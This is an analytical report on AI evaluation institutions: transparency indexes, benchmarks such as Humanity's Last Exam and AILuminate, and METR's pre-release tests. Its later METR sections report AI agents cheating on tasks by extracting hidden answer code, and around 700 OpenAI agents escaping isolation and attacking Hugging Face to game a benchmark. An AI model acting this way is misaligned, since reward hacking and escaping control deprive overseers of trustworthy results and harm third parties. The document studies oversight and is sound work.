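The 17-point fall in 2025 overstates the decline in disclosure, because the team scored a different group of companies. Four were new to the index (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged only 21.5 points. Nine companies appeared in both editions. Excluding AI21 Labs, whose score fell slightly, their average fell by about six points, from 53 in 2024 to 47 in 2025. Individual scores changed much more. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and the French company Mistral by 37.

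Fewer companies filed reports, too. The seven that filed in 2025 averaged 54 points, not far below the average of 58 for the 14 that filed the year before. The six that did not file in 2025 averaged 25.

The questions had also become harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after the model's initial training.

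Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI disclosed that Microsoft Azure supplied its computing power. In 2025 neither disclosed the same information about its newer model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, though it had published one for Llama 2. These cases are better evidence of a decline in transparency than the mean score is.

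### When companies do not answer

The team contacted 23 developers for the 2025 edition, and most did not file a report. One company replied that its staff were too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. The team searched public sources and wrote the reports itself for six prominent companies that had not filed, including Anthropic. Anthropic responded after seeing its provisional scores.

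The researchers searched by hand and also used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found extra material on 13 indicators per company and missed material that people had found on eight. The researchers reviewed everything the agent retrieved and did the scoring themselves, which reduces the possible conflict of interest in using Anthropic's model to help grade Anthropic.

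Companies that do not write their own reports tend to lose points, especially on training data and compute. On 59% of the indicators about resources, only companies that had written their own reports scored any points. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part and were not scored. Companies that expect a low score therefore have a reason to refuse, since the team may decide not to score them.

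### Disclosure on paper

The index may reward companies for filling in forms well. In 2025 the team gave companies model answers, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed their format. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. A company can even earn a point on an indicator without providing the required information, if it explains that it doesn't have the information and names the supplier that does.

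Wan and colleagues provide some evidence that bears on this objection. Six indicators depend on things anyone can look up without a report, such as whether the company has released its model's weights or code. Companies that filed reports averaged 4.6 points on these and the others 3.5, so filers were somewhat more open even by this standard. But their lead was much smaller than on the whole index, where they scored more than twice as high. Much of the overall gap therefore probably comes from the reports.

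The reports still have some value. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run, which outsiders could hardly have estimated. But such figures are less sensitive for a small model than for one at the frontier, and the team scores companies' disclosures without auditing their accuracy. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that it answers questions, but very little evidence that its models are safer than those of Anthropic, which scored 46.

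The index is most useful where it scores companies on publishing material that others can use. Twelve of the 13 companies released test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

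### SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades companies using only their published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, for an overall score of 34%.

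That was the highest score. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young industry. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry.

A company has to change its policy to raise its SaferAI grade; a well-written reply is not enough. A firm commitment scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Such a change can have legal consequences, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This partly answers the objection about disclosure on paper, but SaferAI still grades what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a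 document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Conversely, the grade of a company with careful staff but a vague policy would understate how careful it is in practice.

The choice of evidence can change the ranking. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers other evidence about companies' safety work, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest, since it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Readers can check that grade because SaferAI publishes its reasons, with quotations, for all 780 scores. SaferAI could not grade six companies, including Mistral, that had promised frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024 but had not published them.

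### The AI Index and its suppliers

HAI's AI Index mainly compiles other people's measurements. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) dates it to 2017, and the ninth edition appeared in April 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges data from Epoch AI, GitHub, LinkedIn, Lightcast, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. HAI provides the staff, and outside partners support the work. HAI calls the Index independent, but its steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, all companies whose products the Index covers.

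Much of what the Index can measure depends on the data its suppliers collect. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025. An automated monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. Both counts are rising, so the trend is more believable than either total. A survey of businesses by McKinsey and the Index has no responses from China, a large gap in a report on AI worldwide.

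HAI publishes the public data behind its charts, but readers would need LinkedIn's records to check LinkedIn's figures. If a supplier stopped providing data, HAI would have to find a substitute or drop the measure.

When AI companies withhold information, the Index can sometimes use an estimate. For example, it estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, although xAI disclosed no emissions for the earlier model that the Transparency Index examined. The five significant figures make this look much more certain than such an estimate can be. Missing code is harder to replace, and ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code.

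A compilation can also repeat its sources' errors or omit their caveats. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, includes the HELM Arabic ranking. HAI published the chapter about seven weeks before CRFM's correction, so its figures probably contain the error. The chapter also presents the Transparency Index's fall from 58 to 40 (rounding the mean down) as evidence that companies grew less transparent, without mentioning the new indicators or the different set of companies. Legislators and journalists who read only the AI Index would therefore get an exaggerated picture of the decline. They might also think the two indexes found it independently, when the AI Index is repeating the Transparency Index's result.

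### Gaps in safety results

In their introduction to the 2026 edition, the Index's co-chairs write that benchmarks are saturating, that "frontier labs are disclosing less", and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. The chapter on responsible AI supports the point about disclosure with a comparison of seven leading models. Developers had reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but only five of 63, or 8%, on nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities. Stanford HAI cautions that labs also run internal safety tests, which outsiders cannot easily compare.

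These gaps resemble the ones that led CRFM to build HELM. CRFM had filled some of the current gaps with HELM Safety by running five safety benchmarks itself on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and others. But by 2025 most new models scored between 0.90 and 0.98, too close together to show which was safer. Harder tests might separate them again, but CRFM has stopped adding evaluations to HELM.

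## Benchmarks built by consortia: Humanity's Last Exam and AILuminate

HELM depended on the staff of one university centre, while a consortium spreads the work of building a benchmark more widely. In a contributor consortium, individuals write the questions, and a few organisers choose among them and publish the result. The 2,500 very hard academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came from about 1,000 such contributors. In a member consortium, organisations join, usually for a fee, and write the rules of the test together. AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers, comes from a consortium of this kind, MLCommons, whose members include companies that make chatbots.

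### Recruiting a thousand question-writers

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised HLE with Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI labs. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*, they crowdsourced the questions from experts in the autumn of 2024. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. Most accepted questions earned no money, but their writers could become co-authors of the paper. The Nature version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), credits an "HLE Contributors Consortium" alongside the two organisers.

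This brought in knowledge that no single research group has. One question requires translating a Roman-era inscription in Palmyrene script, and another is about a small bone in hummingbirds. About 41% of the questions are mathematics, so the coverage is less even than these examples suggest.

The labs whose models are tested on Humanity's Last Exam have no say in the results. The questions are public, so anyone can run the test. Scale AI hosts a leaderboard and has labs as customers, but this conflict of interest matters less when other testers can repeat its measurements.

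### What the model filter let through

Before any person reviewed a question, the organisers gave it to several leading models, including GPT-4o, and rejected it if the models could answer it. They made some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

The filter guaranteed low scores at the start. Suppose two models each answer 20 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and 15 of those are the same. If the organisers remove the questions the first model answered, 80 remain. The first model now scores zero and the second scores 6% (five of 80), although they did equally well on the original 100. In practice, the models used for filtering scored a little above zero, because a model that fails a question once may get it right on another try. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near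 zero are not strong evidence of progress.

The same filter can also raise the share of questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes as too hard for AI. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100, had wrong answers and all of them passed. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. The true figures are unknown, partly because contributors could revise a question and try again.

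Human reviewers then had to find the mistakes. The organisers did not require them to check every answer fully, and according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question. The number of questions helps explain why. Reviewing 13,000 questions for five minutes each takes more than 1,000 hours, and an hour each would have taken one person over six years of full-time work.

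Scale Labs separately used search-enabled models from OpenAI and Perplexity to find questions that a web search could answer. It removed these questions and replaced some of them from a backup pool.

### The disputed chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It had tested its agents on these questions and found some of the official answers puzzling. Using its own software and human experts, it concluded that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points.

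One disputed question in Humanity's Last Exam asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and too reactive to count as noble. It attributed the benchmark's errors to the incentive to write questions that models would fail. That explanation fits the benchmark's filter, which removed questions when models gave the official answer.

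By September, Phan and colleagues had replied in a revised version of the paper. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and they found 18% disagreement in a subset centred on biology, chemistry and health. In that subset, the figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's.

The rule makes a large difference. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of real errors and wrongly disputes 5% of sound answers. If an objection from one of two reviewers is enough to flag an answer, they catch 96% of the errors but also flag nearly 10% of the sound answers. If both must object, they flag almost no sound answers but catch only 64% of the errors. FutureHouse's 29% may therefore be too high and the makers' 18% too low. Even 18% is high for a test promoted for its expert knowledge. Chemistry and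 biology make up less than a fifth of HLE, however, so the 29% is not an estimate for the whole exam.

Anyone could download HLE's questions, and an outside group found the problem within six months of publication. The errors in FrontierMath, whose questions are mostly secret, became known only after more than a year. HLE's organisers also keep a private holdout set, but developers can still train models on the public questions.

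### HLE-Diamond and the scores of late 2026

The makers have since cleaned up the exam with help from research communities and released HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index of model intelligence.

Scores on the original had risen quickly by then. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning test, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38% in February. Several models using tools such as web search had passed 50% by the same month, according to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. That leaderboard's figures link to the companies' own announcements, including one for Zoom's system.

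| Date | Model | Test | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | HLE | 8% | Phan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | HLE, with tools | 54.7% | Anthropic, listed by Zoom |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | HLE, 2,158 text-only questions | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond, no tools | 68% | Artificial Analysis |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE, with tools | 74.2% | Anthropic |

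The filter cannot explain a rise this large, so most of it must reflect better models, training on similar or leaked questions, or both. The questions and answers are online, so a model with web access could look up the answers unless the lab blocks those pages. Scores on the original exam are also approaching their ceiling, since a model that always answered correctly would score only about 85% if 15.4% of the official answers are wrong.

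Cleaning up the questions also raises scores. If the answer key was wrong for 15.4% of the questions on Fable 5's test and the model matched none of those wrong answers, removing those questions would raise its score from 55.5% to about 66%. Opus 5.5's 68% on HLE-Diamond is therefore not evidence of a 12-point improvement over Fable 5. Artificial Analysis gives another reason not to compare the two scores: its earlier tests had no questions with images, and HLE-Diamond has 272.

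HLE-Diamond does more to correct HLE's errors than to reduce its exposure, because HLE-Diamond's questions are also public. Even with a perfect answer key, HLE would still consist of short, closed questions, and answering those is quite different from doing research.

### How MLCommons came to grade safety

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers can train and run AI models. In 2019 MLPerf's *Press Releases* described a consortium of more than 40 companies and researchers from leading universities. Companies still write many of these tests. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, a 2026 MLCommons message, thanks task-force chairs from the chipmaker Nvidia and the computer maker Dell. These companies know what their customers run, and there is limited room to dispute a measurement of speed.

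Harm is much harder to measure. MLCommons released a trial version of its safety test, version 0.5, in 2024. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the test's makers found a series of flaws that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the next version, AILuminate 1.0, which AIwire dates to 4 December 2024.

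*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents its benchmark as an industry standard made through an open process. The paper's listed affiliations include Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm, along with universities, NASA and the European Commission's AI Office. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam each supplied questions in their own field, whereas AILuminate's participants had to agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

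### From 12,000 prompts to a grade

AILuminate 1.0 covers twelve kinds of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction and similar weapons. Five are non-physical: defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property and non-violent crimes. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal), depend more on the product's purpose.

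The definitions have to be simple enough for a program to apply. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* counts specialised advice as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer. A company can easily satisfy this rule by adding a disclaimer to bad medical advice without improving the advice itself.

MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts for each language. It has made about half of them public for practice and keeps the 12,000 for the official test private. Experts wrote all the prompts in the voice of an ordinary user who has harmful intentions or is at risk of self-harm. The tester sends a prompt, records one reply, and passes the reply to a group of AI models that MLCommons has tuned to recognise violations. No person reads every answer, and the test has no follow-up prompts.

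The grade depends on how a system compares with a reference that MLCommons builds from the two safest "accessible" systems, meaning open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If the reference gives violating answers to 240 of the 12,000 prompts, or 2%, the grades are as follows.

| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
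| Very Good | Less than half the reference's count | Fewer than 120 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times | 361 to 720 |
| Poor | More than three times | More than 720 |

"Good" thus means about as safe as good small models are now, so a system's grade can change even if the system doesn't. A chatbot with 192 violations is Good against this reference, but if better small models cut the reference's count to 120, it would become Fair. This keeps pressure on companies to improve, though a buyer comparing grades from different years could easily misread them.

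Mistakes by the automated graders matter most for the safest systems. Suppose the graders catch every violation but also flag 0.5% of harmless answers. They would then record 60 violations for a perfectly safe chatbot, which would miss Excellent by a wide margin. A system with a true violation rate of 0.8%, against 2% for the reference, should be rated Very Good. The false alarms raise the two rates to about 1.3% and 2.5%, and since 1.3 is slightly more than half of 2.5, the system drops to Good. MLCommons acknowledges that the choice of prompts and the automatic grading both introduce considerable variance.

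It also warns that a good grade means only that the test found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. If a model produces no violations on 1,000 prompts about one hazard, its true violation rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The result is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in long conversations or as an agent acting on a computer.

### Companies can keep their results out

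MLCommons chooses which systems to test based on public interest, but providers can prevent publication. Its page of French results has grades for three systems: Very Good for Mistral Large with output moderation, and Good for two small models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini. The page also lists three systems that qualified but were left out: xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, and a version of Llama adapted by Nvidia. In each case, the provider had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results.

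Nvidia's absence is awkward because the AILuminate paper lists its first author, Ghosh, with an Nvidia address. A company can help write the safety standard and still avoid a public grade. The opt-out, which HLE does not offer, does not seem to be limited to members, and MLCommons deserves credit for listing the companies that used it. As with Stanford's Transparency Index, companies that expect poor marks have the most reason to stay out, so the published grades probably make the industry look safer than it is.

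Member funding makes it harder for MLCommons to adopt a stricter rule. If it insisted on publishing every grade, it would risk losing fees and expert staff, though there is no public evidence that a member has threatened to withdraw either. As at Arena, rivalry between the companies guards against favouritism towards one of them, but it doesn't prevent a rule that suits them all, such as the right to withhold a result.

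Outsiders are also less able to find errors in AILuminate than in HLE. They can study the practice prompts, but a group like FutureHouse could not audit the 12,000 private prompts without MLCommons' help. BenchRisk, a method from the 2025 paper on benchmark failures, partly substitutes for such an audit by scoring how likely a benchmark is to mislead its users. All 26 benchmarks scored showed significant risk. But BenchRisk grew directly out of the list of flaws in version 0.5, so it is closer to a published internal review than to an outside audit.

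### Versions and adoption since 2025

MLCommons added French to AILuminate in 2025 and has been working on Chinese and Hindi. It has also drafted a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The test compares a model's safety before and during an attack, using text alone or text with an image. For example, a model that gives safe answers 98% of the time normally and 80% under attack has dropped 18 percentage points. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes further work on agents and on tests suited to different cultures.

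Stanford HAI included both AILuminate and the jailbreak draft in its AI Index for 2026, which is the clearest sign of wider use. MLCommons also hopes to inform purchasers and standards bodies, and companies can apply to have their own systems tested. The involvement of so many companies should make adoption easier, since their engineers already know the hazard definitions they helped settle, but this is weaker evidence of take-up than a procurement rule or contract requiring a particular grade. The systems on the French page date from 2024 and early 2025, so their grades are of little use to someone choosing a model in late 2026.

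The jailbreak draft is even less useful to that buyer because, under MLCommons' policy for tests still in development, it covers only open-weight models and does not name them.

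## Tests before release and inquiries after incidents

A company that keeps its grade out of AILuminate cannot easily stop others from testing a chatbot it already sells. Before release, only the company has the model, so outsiders can test only the version the company provides, and only for as long as it allows.

### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Its first listed test, from March 2023, covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, the team announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate organisation, and it took its present name that December. METR now lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. It produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three are about Chinese models. Some of the partnership reports came out too late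 to inform the public at launch. The one on GPT-4o, for example, appeared in August 2024, nearly three months after OpenAI released the model.

The time allowed for testing has varied without a clear trend. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with Claude's help. But METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 the following February. It had three weeks for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November.

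Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and AEF-1 describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. METR spent three weeks on GPT-5, or about 15 business days. Evaluators may also learn less in two weeks now than they did in 2024, because stronger models require longer and harder tasks.

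### The terms of four tests

METR usually publishes some of the terms of a test with the results. The table compares its test of GPT-5, described in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, with its tests of Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026).

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) |
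|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Three weeks | Not stated | Not stated | 10 business days |
| Model version | Pre-release checkpoints | Pre-release model | Final version and a "railfree" one | Pre-release model |
| Reasoning visible | Yes | Not stated | Yes, in raw form | Yes |
| Internal information | Answers to an "assurance checklist" | A small amount about capabilities | Answers to a risk questionnaire; a set-up guide | 212 benchmark scores; questionnaire answers; a staff interview |
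| Lab's say over the text | OpenAI had to approve it | Not stated | OpenAI had to approve it | Anthropic could edit it; METR signed off |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. "Railfree" seems to mean that OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 later in September, again with ten business days of access. According to METR (2026), the agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR tried to assess whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It stressed that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

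Anthropic still gets some benefit from such a test. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as having tested the model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long document published with the model, concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could easily think that outsiders had verified the company's conclusion, which METR had specifically said it was not doing.

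Less is public about the terms other evaluators get. SecureBio had eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, to assess two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological risks. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. That decision seems right, since people might have read a few days of uneventful testing as reassurance, but it did not delay Anthropic's release of the model on 5 February.

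### How limited access biases a result

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate an evaluator's access to the model from the information the evaluator gets about it and from the time allowed. They combine the first two into three access levels:

- AL1: the evaluator can send queries and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning, but learns very little else about it. This might be enough for a minor update.
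- AL2: the evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and receives substantial information. This might suit a model with significantly greater capabilities.
- AL3: the evaluator has full access to the internals, can train the model further, and receives comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in capability, or a case in which the decision to release depends on the result.

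Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the European code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 fall between AL1 and AL2, because METR could only query the models but received more than minimal information.

Evaluators who lack time usually underestimate a model. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task on one attempt in ten. An evaluator with time for five attempts has a 41% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), while one with time for 20 has an 88% chance. A rushed evaluator is also less likely to notice that the model failed because a tool was broken. Lack of time can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model, because they may be unable to rerun a surprising success to check whether it was a fluke.

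Refusals also lower scores. If a model could complete 60% of a set of tasks but refuses a third of them regardless of difficulty, it will score 40%. Testing a version without safeguards avoids much of this problem, and seeing the model's reasoning helps evaluators distinguish refusal from inability. Evaluators who can train the model further may also bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal.

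Missing information can bias a result in either direction. If the lab doesn't share a better scaffold it has developed for the model, the evaluator's score will be too low. If the lab doesn't disclose that it trained the model on very similar tasks, the score will overstate what the model can do elsewhere. An early checkpoint may be weaker than the released model, or it may have abilities that later safety training makes harder to draw out.

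METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large such errors can be. The model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting it as success, as an evaluator who missed the cheating would have done, gave more than 270 hours, over 20 times as long. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

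METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was a sensible use of the information, but it meant that the conclusion of an outside test depended partly on the company's own measurements.

METR's tests were not difficult enough to establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's capability. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. The results therefore establish only a minimum level of capability. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

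### What a lab can remove

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But because OpenAI had this legal power, METR warns that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", although it calls the arrangement an excellent step forward. METR had accepted the same kind of approval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025.

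Lucas Sato of METR has listed some of what OpenAI's review removed from an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5. The list includes longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of the assurance checklist. Sato says that no redaction affected the conclusions or the tone. This is probably true, but readers have to take it on trust because they would need the missing extracts to check it.

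Reviews are more transparent when the evaluator comments publicly on the redactions. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by sabotaging work. It gave METR the report with and without redactions, along with an internal critique of it. METR also asked for further details, including whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions small and reasonable and agreed that the risk was low.

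The review also changed Anthropic's report. METR's earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic fixed some of the problems. Anthropic also disclosed more about what it had redacted, at METR's suggestion. These changes are better evidence that the review mattered than METR's agreement with the report's conclusion.

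Reviews like this vary a lot in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. A reviewer who sees only the company's own account can find weak arguments in it, but is unlikely to find facts the company left out.

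### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

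METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on the OpenAI agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Each company could still redact information about itself, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

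Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. This option could bias the report in the same way as AILuminate's opt-out.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The first policy is fairly close to ordinary editorial caution, but the second has a bigger drawback, because a government or customer would want to know which company had the weakest safeguards, and companies would have more reason to improve if the answer were public. METR warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

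### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the incident later that month. On 28 July METR published a proposal for independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reported that under the proposal, companies would log incidents systematically and examine the most serious ones in depth. The next day METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to METR, OpenAI brought it into an investigation that was already under way.

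METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the inquiry. OpenAI chose the period METR would examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had proposed, such as how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour.

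METR's proposal had also recommended asking how training produces such behaviour and whether an incident is part of a wider pattern. The agreement left out both questions, as well as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how good the company's own investigation was. A regulator would probably have wanted to examine the safeguards first.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set could have left out much of what the agents were doing before and around the attack. In its drafts, METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for a total of six days.

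By the third visit, METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had sent them. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The team could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and had to ask OpenAI staff for any further data.

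Three people could not read all this in six days, because each would have had to read more than 70 very long transcripts a day. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR found that the model made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. METR's broad findings are less vulnerable to these problems than its accounts of individual agents, because the team could check the broad findings against the messages as well as the transcripts.

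METR published its report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be looking for information that would help them cheat on the benchmark. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment informed its own analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or try to confirm its claims.

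OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. METR's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR admits it knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI supplied more data after METR criticised the first set, which is good evidence that it cooperated, but METR could not have compelled it to do so.

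### Models that never reach release

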